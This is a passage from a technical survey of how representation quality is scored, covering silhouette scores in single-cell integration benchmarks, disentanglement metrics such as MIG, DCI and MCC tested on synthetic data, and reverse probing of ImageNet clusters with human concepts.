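One might hope to settle the choice of score from first principles. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered clustering functions, which take the distances between items and return a clustering. He proposed three properties that such a function should have:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clustering unchanged.
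- Richness: for every possible clustering, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- Consistency: if members of the same cluster move closer together and members of different clusters move further apart, the function still returns the same clustering.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering function has all three properties, although for any two of them there are natural functions that have both. Some readers took the theorem to mean that a general theory of clustering is impossible.

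Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the problem comes from applying consistency to clustering functions. In their example, six good clusters each become tighter and move apart unevenly, forming three distant groups. The six clusters are no worse than before, but a division into three is now better, and Kleinberg's consistency forbids the function from switching to it. *Clustering Redemption* similarly objects that a permitted change can split one cluster into two obvious halves, yet the function must still return the old clustering.

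Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the three properties to quality measures, which take a dataset and a clustering and return a number. Consistency now requires only that the original clustering's score doesn't get worse, even if another clustering's score improves by more. They prove that these versions are compatible by constructing a measure that satisfies all three. It uses one representative item from each cluster and divides every other item's distance to the closest representative by its distance to the second closest. The score is the lowest average ratio that any choice of representatives gives, and lower scores are better. The measure also satisfies a fourth axiom, which requires the score to depend only on the distances between items, not on their identities.

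The silhouette is scale-invariant, because a common factor cancels out of its formula. It is also consistent in the new sense, because the permitted changes can only lower a and raise b. But scale invariance only covers multiplying all distances by the same number, so stretching a single axis can still change the score. The axioms also concern clusterings of one dataset under one set of distances, so they provide no basis for comparing a silhouette of 0.4 in one model's latent space with 0.6 in another's.

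### From one latent space to several

Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, proved that scoring each model's clustering in that model's own latent space, as many papers do, can rank the models wrongly. This can happen even with a score that, given enough data, always ranks the better of two clusterings higher when both are in the same space. If the difference between the spaces can outweigh the largest difference between clusterings within a space, the better clustering is not certain to score higher, however much data there is. For example, a model that places its clusters far apart but puts a few items on the wrong side of a boundary can have a higher silhouette than a model that makes no errors but leaves smaller gaps.

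The number of entries in the vectors can also affect the silhouette. Wang and Ye show that, under certain conditions, all distances between a fixed number of random points become nearly equal as the number of entries grows. The ratio b/a then approaches 1 and the silhouette approaches 0. A model with 4,096 entries per vector could therefore score lower than a model with 64. The effect is likely to be weaker in trained models because the entries of their vectors are often strongly correlated.

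Wang and Ye propose scoring every clustering in several latent spaces, finding a group of spaces that rank the clusterings similarly, and taking a weighted average of the scores from those spaces. In their experiments, this matched the true labels better than the usual method. But the approach relies on agreement between spaces, and several models could agree because they all group photographs by lighting.

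### Silhouettes for cells

The most detailed tests of the silhouette come from biology. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and a model compresses each cell's measurements into a vector. Cells from different laboratories or processing runs also differ for technical reasons, called batch effects. Integration methods try to compute a latent space in which cells of the same type lie together regardless of batch.

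Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, compared 16 data integration methods on 13 tasks with more than 1.2 million cells. They combined 14 scores, weighting those for removing batch effects at 40% and those for preserving biological differences at 60%. Both groups include a version of the silhouette.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, object to both versions. They found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone that used a silhouette to score the removal of batch effects. The silhouette was originally meant to help choose the number of clusters when an algorithm clusters the points in a single latent space. In their first simulation, which has three true clusters, K-means gets an average silhouette of 0.72 with K = 2, 0.78 with K = 3 and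 0.62 with K = 4, so the correct number scores highest.

Integration studies use outside labels, such as cell types, instead of the algorithm's clusters, and they compare scores between latent spaces. The cell-type silhouette is the ordinary silhouette of the labelled groups, rescaled as (s + 1)/2 to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 is therefore poor, because it means that the cell types overlap.

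Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated three two-dimensional latent spaces with clearly separated cell types. The spaces differed only in the spread of the groups and the distance between them, which have no biological meaning here. The three spaces were equally valid, but their cell-type silhouettes were 0.77, 0.86 and 0.93, and a benchmark would count these as differences in quality.

Three other simulated spaces showed the opposite error. One had strong batch effects, one had cell types that resembled each other, and one was an artificial edge case, yet all three scored 0.65. Someone who saw only the score could not tell whether the integration had failed or the cell types were similar. Labelled groups make this problem worse because they can take irregular shapes that a clustering algorithm would never produce.

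### The nearest-cluster problem

Researchers score the removal of batch effects by treating each batch as a cluster and checking whether the clusters overlap. The usual version computes 1 − |s| for each cell, where s is the cell's silhouette, then averages this within each cell type and then across types. A silhouette near 0 gives a score near 1, which is supposed to mean that the batches are well mixed.

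But b is the distance to the nearest other cluster only, so the batch score can miss large differences between batches that are farther apart. Suppose one cell type comes in four batches, two from each of two hospitals. Batches from the same hospital overlap completely, while the hospitals lie far apart. For a typical cell, the average distance is 1 to its own batch, 1 to the other batch from its hospital, and 10 to each of the remaining two. Both a and b are 1, so the silhouette is 0 and the batch score is a perfect 1.

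Rautenstrauch and Ohler call this the nearest-cluster issue and reproduce it in a simulation with four samples. The batch score was 0.98 with no batch effect, 0.96 with a mild one and 0.98 with a strong one.

An older version of the score, which puts all the cells of a batch into one cluster regardless of cell type, was even more erratic. In another simulation, it was nearly the same for an integrated space (0.98) and an unintegrated one (0.96). Rautenstrauch and Ohler discourage its use in general.

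### Bone marrow, lung and breast

Rautenstrauch and Ohler first noticed the problem in data from a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The data consist of bone marrow cells from several donors and sites, and technical differences are larger between sites than between donors at the same site. The batches therefore form groups, as in the example of the two hospitals. Rautenstrauch and Ohler took four samples from two sites and produced latent spaces with no, weak, effective and even stronger correction. They also examined the full dataset and two large atlases, which are collections of cells from one organ.

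| Dataset | Cells | Batch silhouette | Cell-type silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples | 24,704 | Wrong order; some worse spaces score higher | Almost equal for no correction and weak correction |
| Bone marrow, full | 69,249 | Same problem | Same problem |
| Lung atlas | 584,944 | Correct order, but small differences | Similar for weak and effective correction |
| Breast atlas | 51,367 | Reverse order; the worst space scores highest | Correct order |

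The breast atlas gives the clearest evidence both for and against the silhouette. Selecting a method by batch silhouette would have led to the worst one, but the cell-type silhouette ranked the same spaces as expected. Rautenstrauch and Ohler note that this atlas has well-separated cell types and limited batch effects. The silhouette can evidently work when the groups have simple shapes, but users can rely on it only if they know the shapes beforehand.

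These results depend on knowing the correct order of the spaces. Rautenstrauch and Ohler inferred it from the strength of the correction and treated differences between donors as negligible noise, but a biologist who studies those differences might want a different order. Rautenstrauch and Ohler used their own integration model, liam, for the bone marrow data. The best lung and breast spaces came from the atlases' creators, however, so the failures aren't limited to one model.

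### Scores that did better

ARI and normalised mutual information (NMI) ranked the spaces as expected on all these datasets. To compute them, Rautenstrauch and Ohler clustered each latent space with the Leiden algorithm, which groups cells by their links to near neighbours, and compared the clusters with the cell types. Both scores use the latent distances only to form the clusters, so once the clusters match the cell types, moving them further apart does not raise the scores.

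They still depend on the clustering. Leiden's resolution setting affects the number of clusters, and the standard procedure tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest score. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Rautenstrauch and Ohler compared this with a stricter rule that allows only clusterings whose number of clusters is within 20% of the true number of cell types. For one version of the full bone marrow data, the unrestricted procedure chose 12 clusters, although there are 22 cell types. In several cases the two rules gave different rankings of the latent spaces. As in HOLE, the labels also help to select the clusters, which inflates every space's score.

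Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose a corrected silhouette for batch effects, called BRAS, which defines b as the average distance to cells in all other batches. In the example of the two hospitals, b becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, the silhouette rises to 6/7, and the batch score falls from 1 to 0.14. By default, BRAS also uses the angle between vectors instead of the straight-line distance, which made the differences between spaces clearer. BRAS ranked all the real and simulated gene-activity datasets correctly, as did CiLISI, an existing score that measures how well batches mix among each cell's neighbours.

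Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE*, tested a wider range of batch scores, including the silhouette, two measures of mixing among neighbours, and a measure of how well cells of the same type connect to each other. They built scenarios that isolate one difficulty at a time, including unequal batches, cell types that appear in only some batches, and clusters of different shapes. According to Myradov and colleagues, each score captures only part of an integration's quality, so benchmarks often report conflicting rankings.

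Myradov and colleagues propose a new score, sBEE. The scib-metrics documentation page *scib_metrics.sbee* describes its two parts. The first measures whether a cell lies closer to cells of its type from its own batch than to those from other batches. The second measures whether the mix of batches among its neighbours matches the overall mix for that cell type. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a cell that scores 1 on one part and 0.1 on the other gets 0.18. Myradov and colleagues report stable results across their scenarios, but as with BRAS, the evidence comes from the people who designed the score. Both scores also require cell-type labels.

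Two papers from 2026, *Robust integration of single-cell datasets with imbalanced modality composition* and *Systematic benchmarking and optimal strategy selection of cross-species integration methods*, still include the older batch silhouette among their scores.

### High scores for a distorted space

Better formulas don't remove the dependence on labels. Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) showed this in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands* by building Islander, a small network that would score well but be of little use. Islander trains directly on the cell-type labels. On 11 atlases totaling more than 3.5 million cells, it beat all other methods on the standard set of 12 scores.

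Islander's latent space consists of tight, well-separated islands, one for each cell type. In the developing lung, some types of fibroblast, a connective tissue cell, blend into each other, but Islander splits this continuum into separate pieces and obscures the order of developmental stages. The positions of the islands are also largely arbitrary. Wang and colleagues trained the model three times and listed the five cell types nearest to one kind of fibroblast in each run. The three lists included as many as 14 different types, even though the overall scores were similar.

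Wang and colleagues then scored the same vectors with the same formulas against broader cell types. Islander's score dropped to 0.523, below the 0.557 of principal component analysis, a simple linear compression, and well below the 0.701 of the best method, scVI. A biologist who wants to know which cell types are related would learn little from Islander's map, and the scores against the fine labels did not reveal this.

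### Topics made of genes

In *scE2TM*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared clustering scores with measures meant to capture interpretability more directly. Their model describes each cell as a mixture of topics, each a weighted list of genes. They defined ten interpretability measures and applied them to this model and others on 20 datasets.

Topic coherence here measures how often a topic's top genes take part in the same biological processes, according to a reference database. Topic diversity is the share of top genes that are unique across all topics, and topic quality is coherence multiplied by diversity. Other measures cover how many distinct known pathways (sets of cooperating genes) the topics match and how rarely those pathways repeat. Interpretation purity is the share of cells that belong to the most common cell type in their topic, when each cell is assigned to its strongest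 topic.

Topic quality and the pathway measures of quality had correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 with ARI and NMI. Interpretation purity had correlations above 0.6, which is unsurprising because purity, ARI and NMI all compare groups of cells with the same cell-type labels. The weak correlations are more informative, because topic quality and the pathway measures use knowledge about genes that the labels don't contain.

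Some models scored well on some measures and poorly on others. SPRUCE and d-scIGM had very high topic coherence, but on some datasets their topic diversity was close to 0.1, so they were repeatedly finding the same few groups of genes. Another model, scVI-LD, had good clustering scores and topic quality but the second-lowest interpretation purity.

Chen and colleagues conclude that good clustering does not guarantee biologically meaningful topics. Their data support this for the measures they chose, but they did not ask biologists whether topics with higher quality scores were easier to understand. They cite a strong correlation between topic coherence and human judgements in text analysis. Whether this correlation holds for genes is still unknown, because matching a reference database of biological processes is a different standard from being understood by a person reading a list of genes.

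## Simulations with known factors: scores for single dimensions

In the biological tests of the silhouette, Rautenstrauch and Ohler had to infer which latent space was best. Synthetic datasets remove this uncertainty because a program draws each image from known values of generative factors, such as shape, size and position. Researchers can use these values to work out how well a representation separates the factors, then check whether a score matches the result.

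Most scores tested this way apply to single entries of the latent vector, called latents. They measure disentanglement, the property that each latent carries one generative factor. Researchers associate disentanglement with interpretability because, if size had its own latent, a person could read an object's size from one number. None of these simulations tests whether people find high-scoring models easier to use.

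### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used two synthetic datasets. dSprites has 737,280 images of simple shapes, one for each combination of shape (3 kinds), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The other dataset shows 50 artificial faces from different angles and in different lighting. In both, the factors vary independently, so knowing a shape's size gives no information about its position.

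Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the images and record the value of every latent.
2. Estimate the MI between each latent and each factor.
3. For each factor, find the two latents with the highest MI and subtract the lower value from the higher.
4. Divide this gap by the factor's entropy.
5. Average the results over all factors.

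For a single factor v, the score is therefore

[I(z_a; v) − I(z_b; v)] / H(v),

where z_a and z_b are the most and second most informative latents. The division puts all factors on the same scale. In dSprites, horizontal position has an entropy of 5 bits and size only 2.6, so position would otherwise count for more.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for using the gap between the two highest MI values for each factor, although averaging only the highest would be simpler. First, if the model mixes the factors, several latents may each carry much information about the same factor, and subtracting the second-highest MI lowers the score. Second, they want a compact representation, in which no second latent repeats what the first provides.

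The second step can be done in more than one way. The usual models in this field are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image to a few latents and reconstruct it from them. For each image, the encoder gives every latent a mean and a spread instead of a single number. Chen and colleagues estimate MI from these distributions in a pass through the whole dataset. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, use only the means for 10,000 images and sort each latent's values into 20 bins. The two procedures may therefore give the same model different MIGs.

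### Two fair bits

The smallest useful example has two factors, which are independent fair bits. Suppose a model copies the first bit to one latent and the second bit to another. For each factor, one latent has an MI of 1 bit with it and the other has 0. The factor's entropy is 1 bit, so MIG is 1.

Now suppose the latents hold the sum and the difference of the two bits. Half the time the sum is 0 or 2, which determines both bits. Otherwise it is 1, which leaves the first bit completely uncertain. The sum therefore has an MI of 0.5 bits with the first bit, and by the same reasoning so does the difference. The gap is zero, and the same is true for the second bit, so MIG is 0. The two latents together still determine both bits, since adding them and halving gives the first bit, and subtracting the difference from the sum and halving gives the second. A MIG of 0 therefore means that no factor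 has a single most informative latent, even if the latents together contain all the information.

Three other scores treat this example differently. To compute DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), one trains a predictor for each factor and records how important each latent is to the prediction. Dividing each latent's importances by their sum gives shares that add up to 1. The latent's disentanglement is 1 minus the ratio of the shares' entropy to the logarithm of the number of factors. It is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall disentanglement score is an average over latents, weighted by their importance. Completeness uses the same formula with the roles of latents and factors swapped, and is high when each factor depends on one latent. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. Below, "DCI" means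 the disentanglement score.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different latent so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. R² is the share of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the latents explains, averaged over factors.

| Latents | MIG | DCI | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
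| First bit; second bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum; difference | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 × first bit + second bit; noise | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| First bit twice; second bit twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(DCI here uses MI as the measure of importance.)

In the third row, MIG is perfect even though one latent carries both factors and the other carries nothing, because each factor has a single informative latent. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, explain that MIG measures completeness, which any representation with only one latent has. *FAVAE* (2019) reports the same problem in trained models. On a dataset of simple movements, strong regularisation gathered all the factors into one latent and made MIG large. The researchers excluded such cases from their results.

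MIG can even fall when a representation improves. If a copy of the second bit replaces the noise in the third row, the model gains an easily readable latent. But the second bit now has two equally informative latents, so MIG drops from 1 to 0.5. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes a similar improvement, involving shape and colour, that lowers MIG, DCI and a third score.

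In the fourth row, MIG is 0 because every factor has two latents that each capture it perfectly. This duplication is a flaw by Chen and colleagues' standard, but a person could easily interpret any of the four latents.

DCI also has weaknesses. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe 11 latents, each with 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other ten. Each latent clearly has a main factor, but DCI is only 0.6 because small amounts spread over many factors add a lot of entropy. In another example, one latent captures its factor well and a second captures almost nothing, but DCI is 0.957 because the second latent has so little weight. Of the five scores they analysed, only MIG was always high for representations with the property it measures and low for those without it. But MIG measures completeness, which can differ greatly from disentanglement, as the third row shows.

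### Twelve thousand models

By 2018, researchers had proposed several VAE variants meant to learn disentangled representations without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this for every possible dataset.

Two independent, normally distributed factors with equal spread show why. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are also independent and normally distributed, but each mixes the original factors. The original and rotated factors can therefore describe the same images, occurring with the same frequency, so a learner that receives only images has no basis for preferring one set over the other. If its latents match the original factors, they are entangled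 with respect to the rotated ones.

For any set of two or more independent continuous factors, the theorem shows that infinitely many such alternative descriptions exist. A model can still succeed on a particular dataset, because its design may happen to favour the factors that people would choose. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on such built-in biases and that researchers should state them openly.

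They then trained 12,600 models with ten latents each, covering six methods, six regularisation strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

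All the scores except modularity were strongly correlated with each other on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. Modularity is an MI score that is high when each latent depends on at most one factor. MIG and DCI were among the most closely correlated pairs.

Low agreement makes it hard to choose a model. Locatello and colleagues selected the setting that did best by one score on one dataset, then compared a model with that setting to a randomly chosen one. With a new random seed but the same score and dataset, the selected setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials, compared with about half for an uninformative selection rule. This fell to 62.6% when they used a different score, 59.3% when they used a different dataset, and 54.9% when they changed both. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably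 identify good models either.

In the longer 2020 paper, which covers more than 14,000 models, MIG and DCI ranked two models trained on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes in opposite order. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI of 0.77, and the second had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI of 0.94. Although the first model's MIG was twice as high, the two looked about equally disentangled to the researchers, who thought the second might be slightly better because one latent in the first did not keep the object's shape constant.

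To find the source of such disagreements, Locatello and colleagues separated each score into two steps. The first estimates a table of how strongly each latent is related to each factor, and the second turns the table into one number. When they applied different second steps to the same table, MIG agreed closely with DCI's completeness score and less with its disentanglement score, as the formulas suggest. Changing the first step also changed the ranking of models. They recommend DCI's second step, ideally with two different ways of estimating the table. They also found that scores were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable with 100.

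### Encoders built by hand

A trained model's true quality is uncertain even when the factors are known, so a disagreement between scores does not show which one is wrong. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, avoid this problem by using formulas as encoders instead of training models. They generate the factors, usually five for 1,000 samples, and compute the latents from them. Because they know exactly how each encoder treats the factors, they can attribute any wrong result to the score itself.

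They focused mainly on MCC. Among 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering the underlying causes of data, they found 25 that used MCC, nine that used R² and two that used DCI. None of the papers used MIG, and they put most of their own tests of it in the appendix.

Joshi and colleagues set out four requirements for a good score, and no score met them all:

| Requirement | MCC | R² | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
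| Correlation between factors does not affect the score | Fails | Meets | Partly | Fails |
| The score is perfect if the latents keep all independent information, and lower otherwise | Fails | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Extra latents do not affect the score | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Random latents score about 0 | Fails | Meets | Partly | Partly |

MCC violates the first requirement because a mixture of two correlated factors can correlate strongly with both. Suppose two latents each hold the sum of two factors with equal variance. The latents are identical, so nobody could recover the factors separately. Joshi and colleagues show that each latent's correlation with each factor is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the factors. MCC is therefore 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.95 when ρ is 0.8. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for an encoder that mixed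 all the factors.

DCI had the opposite problem. It fell almost to zero with even moderate mixing, so an encoder that mixed the factors without losing information scored about the same as a useless one. MIG could be low even for a perfect encoder, which gave each factor its own latent. With five or more factors, it fell from about 0.8 when they were uncorrelated to about 0.2 when their correlation was 0.99.

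MIG should have been 1 for the uncorrelated factors. Chance may explain part of the shortfall. If both variables have 20 bins, the rule of thumb for chance MI gives about 0.18 nats for unrelated variables in 1,000 samples, which is 6% of the highest possible entropy. MIG subtracts this amount as if it were real information in the latent with the second-highest MI.

### Lost factors

The second requirement concerns encoders that leave factors out. MCC stayed at 1.0 when an encoder kept only one of ten independent factors, because it averages only over the pairs it can form. Joshi and colleagues also prove that DCI approaches 1 in this situation as the number of samples grows. Latents have no importance for a lost factor, so that factor drops out of the weighted average, and DCI can be perfect even when nine of ten factors are missing. This is not entirely consistent with one of their plots,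 where DCI declines steadily as they remove factors, possibly because the proof assumes zero importance for lost factors, while a real predictor trained on 1,000 samples may still assign some. R² fell as it should, roughly matching the share of factors that remained.

However, losing a factor is harmless if the others determine it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with a measurable temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. An encoder that keeps only temperature and current therefore loses no information about resistance or voltage.

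When the encoder dropped a factor that was a function of a single remaining one, R² and DCI stayed near 1, but MIG fell. When the dropped factor depended on two others, as voltage does, no score could distinguish this harmless loss from a real loss of information. R² fell as if information were missing, while MCC stayed at 1.0, as it does whatever the encoder leaves out.

### More latents than factors

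Extra latents caused different errors in different scores. In one test, the encoder replaced each factor with several latents, such as its sine and cosine, no single one of which was enough to recover the factor. The factors remained fully recoverable from the latents together, but MIG declined, and MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many latents as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many. DCI stayed near 1 in this test. For an encoder that mixed all the factors, however, DCI rose from 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to 0.80 with ten times as many.

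Joshi and colleagues describe R² as robust to extra latents in their overview but mark it as failing in their comparison table. Their plots support the table, since R² collapsed when the encoder transformed the factors nonlinearly and added latents that combined several of them.

In the last test, the latents were random numbers with no relation to the factors. MCC should be close to 0, but it was 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. In a finite sample, even unrelated variables have small correlations, typically about 1/√n for n samples. MCC selects the highest of these from m latents, and Joshi and colleagues estimate the result as at least roughly

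√(2 ln m / n).

They advise against trusting MCC when there are more than 0.1 latents per sample, but their formula does not depend on this ratio. The values they tabulate correspond to ten latents and only 10 to 100 samples. For a language model with 4,096 latents, the formula gives 0.20 with 400 samples and only 0.06 with 4,096, even though the second case has one latent per sample. They also recommend computing the score for random vectors of the same size and reporting it next to the real one, which is safer.

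MIG was also above zero for random latents, and Joshi and colleagues think a trustworthy estimate requires at least 500 samples. R² stayed close to 0 throughout, because they fitted the regression on one part of the data and tested it on another.

R² thus held up best with correlated factors and random latents. But like the linear probe, it measures how easy it is to extract information from the whole vector, not whether a person could interpret a single latent. In the two-bit example, it is 1 both for the clean copies and for the sum and difference, because a linear regression can undo the mixing.

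Researchers now run similar simulations for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known features, each of which is a direction in space. Its version of MCC uses the angles between the SAE's directions and the true ones instead of correlations across samples. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 true features to test whether popular SAE scores rise with SAE quality. In a simpler simulation with independent features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, a failure that explained variance alone would not have revealed.

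### Yellow bananas

Real-world attributes are rarely independent, so even a perfect encoder looks entangled. In the fruit example from *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024), a latent that carries only shape still gives information about colour, because most things shaped like a banana are yellow.

When factors are correlated, MIG can rank a representation that mixes them above one that separates them. Suppose the two bits from the earlier example are still fair but now agree 90% of the time. The copy of the second bit then has an MI of 0.53 bits with the first bit, so MIG for the clean copies falls from 1 to 0.47. MIG for the sum and difference rises from 0 to 0.80, because the sum now determines both bits 90% of the time, while the difference does so only 10% of the time.

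Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, propose a dependency-aware version of MIG for models trained with a particular latent assigned to each attribute. The gap for an attribute is its MI with its assigned latent minus its highest MI with any other latent. If that other latent is assigned to another attribute, they divide the gap by the entropy left in the first attribute once the second is known, instead of by its full entropy. For the clean copies of the correlated bits, the gap and the remaining entropy are both 0.47 bits, so the score returns to 1.

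Watcharasupat and Lerch tested the new score on a VAE trained on recordings of single musical notes, with one latent assigned to brightness and another to depth, two properties of timbre that are strongly correlated. Rank correlations showed that the latents had learned their attributes, but MIG was only around 0.01. The new score was much higher and reflected the improvement during training more clearly. It also rose well above 1, which they attribute mainly to the fact that entropy can be negative for continuous variables.

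The two-bit example shows that scores can also exceed 1 without continuous variables. If the sum is assigned to the first bit and the difference to the second, the scores are 1.71 and −1.71. The negative value correctly indicates that the second latent has failed. But an unsupervised model has no assigned latents, and taking the most informative latent for each bit would make both scores 1.71, still higher than for the clean copies. MIG can therefore still give a bad representation a higher score than a good one, even though the new denominator corrects the scale for the good one.

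Almudévar and Ortega instead ask whether a latent gives any further information about the image once the value of its own factor is known. Once we know that a fruit is banana-shaped, for example, a pure shape latent gives no further information about its colour. They call such a latent minimal, and they call it sufficient if it contains everything the image reveals about its factor. With the correlated bits, a copy of the first bit adds no information once that bit is known, whereas the sum also reveals the second bit, so this test ranks the two representations correctly. They report that their method measured disentanglement reliably with both independent and dependent factors, while existing scores failed with dependent ones.

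Correlated attributes can therefore be scored if someone has decided which attributes count as the factors. The data may not determine that choice. In the circuit, the factors could be all four quantities or only temperature and current, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the task. Sepliarskaia and colleagues make the same point with rectangles, which can be described completely by width and length or by width and diagonal. A model with one latent for the width and another for the diagonal separates width and diagonal perfectly, but its diagonal latent mixes width and length.

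## Labelled photographs: predicting image clusters from human concepts

Photographs don't come with a list of generative factors, so in 2022 Laina and colleagues collected many kinds of labels and tested how well a simple classifier could predict each photograph's cluster from its labels. They call the method quantised reverse probing. It is quantised because clusters replace the vectors, and reverse because it predicts clusters from labels, whereas a linear probe predicts labels from vectors.

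### From labels to clusters

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a trained model on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, keep the vectors, and rescale every entry to the same mean and spread.
2. Divide the vectors into 1,000 clusters with K-means.
3. Record which of about 2,300 concepts are present in each photograph.
4. Train a linear classifier, the reverse probe, to predict the cluster from this record, using 80% of the photographs.
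5. Measure its predictions on the other 20%.

The concepts include ImageNet's own 1,000 labels, which people assigned. ImageNet has no human labels for scenes or materials, so Laina and colleagues predicted about 1,340 further concepts using other researchers' "expert" classifiers, mostly trained on other labelled datasets. Roughly 690 of these concepts are kinds of object, 470 are types or attributes of scenes, 110 are materials, and 60 are textures and colours. The rest cover visible text, sentiment and photographic style. For style, they used CLIP, a model of images and text, to match each photograph with sentences such as "a noisy, grainy image".

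Let c be a photograph's cluster and y its list of concepts. The mutual information (MI) between them is H(c) − H(c | y). The sizes of the clusters give the first term, but one cannot get the second by counting, because most combinations of 2,300 concepts occur once or never. The probe's loss L, the average of −ln p where p is the probability it gave to the correct cluster, provides a bound. No predictor can on average do better than one that knows the true probabilities, whose loss is exactly H(c | y). Therefore

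I(c; y) ≥ H(c) − L.

With 1,000 equally sized clusters, H(c) is 6.9 nats, so a loss of 2 nats would mean that the concepts carry at least 4.9 nats of information about the cluster. The loss must be measured on photographs outside the training set, because a probe could memorise its training examples and make the bound too high. Xu and colleagues call this usable information, here with the concepts as input and linear classifiers as the family of predictors.

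### Red squares

The reverse direction helps when a cluster corresponds to a combination of concepts. Laina and colleagues illustrate this with red and blue squares and circles. Suppose a model puts each of the four kinds in a tight cluster of its own:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Red squares | Blue circles |
| Bottom | Blue squares | Red circles |

A linear probe for shape is 100% accurate, because a vertical line separates squares from circles. But no straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour is 50% accurate, no better than chance. This lowers the average for the space to 75%, even though every cluster is easy to name.

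The reverse probe scores each cluster by adding up weights for the concepts present in an image. For the cluster of red squares, it can give "red" and "square" a weight of 1 each. If the other clusters are weighted the same way, a red square scores 2 for its own cluster, 1 for each cluster that shares only its colour or its shape, and 0 for the cluster of blue circles. Multiplying all the weights by a large number brings the probability of the correct cluster close to 1. The probe therefore recovers the full 2 bits of cluster entropy, even though the model has a concept of "red square" without representing "red" separately.

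A linear probe in this direction can express "red and square", but it cannot separate a cluster of red squares and blue circles from a cluster of blue squares and red circles. People would probably find those two clusters strange too, so the restriction seems sensible, but it is still an assumption about what people find easy. The concept lists also record only whether a concept appears somewhere in the photograph, so a green apple on a red tablecloth counts as both "red" and "apple", just as a red apple does.

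### Scores for models of 2019 to 2021

Laina and colleagues scored more than 20 networks, most of them published between 2019 and 2021. The table shows some of them, with normalised mutual information (NMI) and adjusted mutual information (AMI) as percentages. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-Base is a vision transformer.

| Network | Linear probe accuracy | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
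| MoCo-v1, ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 44.4 |
| PCL-v2, ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 62.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| OBoW, ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| Trained with labels, ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| DINO, ViT-Base | 78.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Trained with labels, ViT-Base | – | 94.4 | 93.1 |

Across the ResNet-50 models, the reverse probe's accuracy correlates strongly with linear probe accuracy, but the rankings differ. OBoW, which learns to predict the recurring local patterns, or "visual words", in a photograph, has an NMI 2.8 points higher than DINO's but a lower linear accuracy. PCL-v2's NMI is also slightly higher than DINO's, although its linear accuracy is almost 8 points lower.

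Longer training can also raise one measure while lowering the other. Between 400 and 800 passes through the data, the linear accuracy of DeepCluster-v2 rose from 74.3 to 75.2 while its NMI fell from 70.9 to 69.4.

NMI varied by less than 0.2 points between five separate K-means clusterings, so the starting centres do not explain these gaps. But most entries in the comparison come from a single trained network. Locatello and colleagues found that random seeds had a large effect on disentanglement scores, and without repeated training runs it is hard to know whether a gap of 2.8 points is due to the method or to the particular training run.

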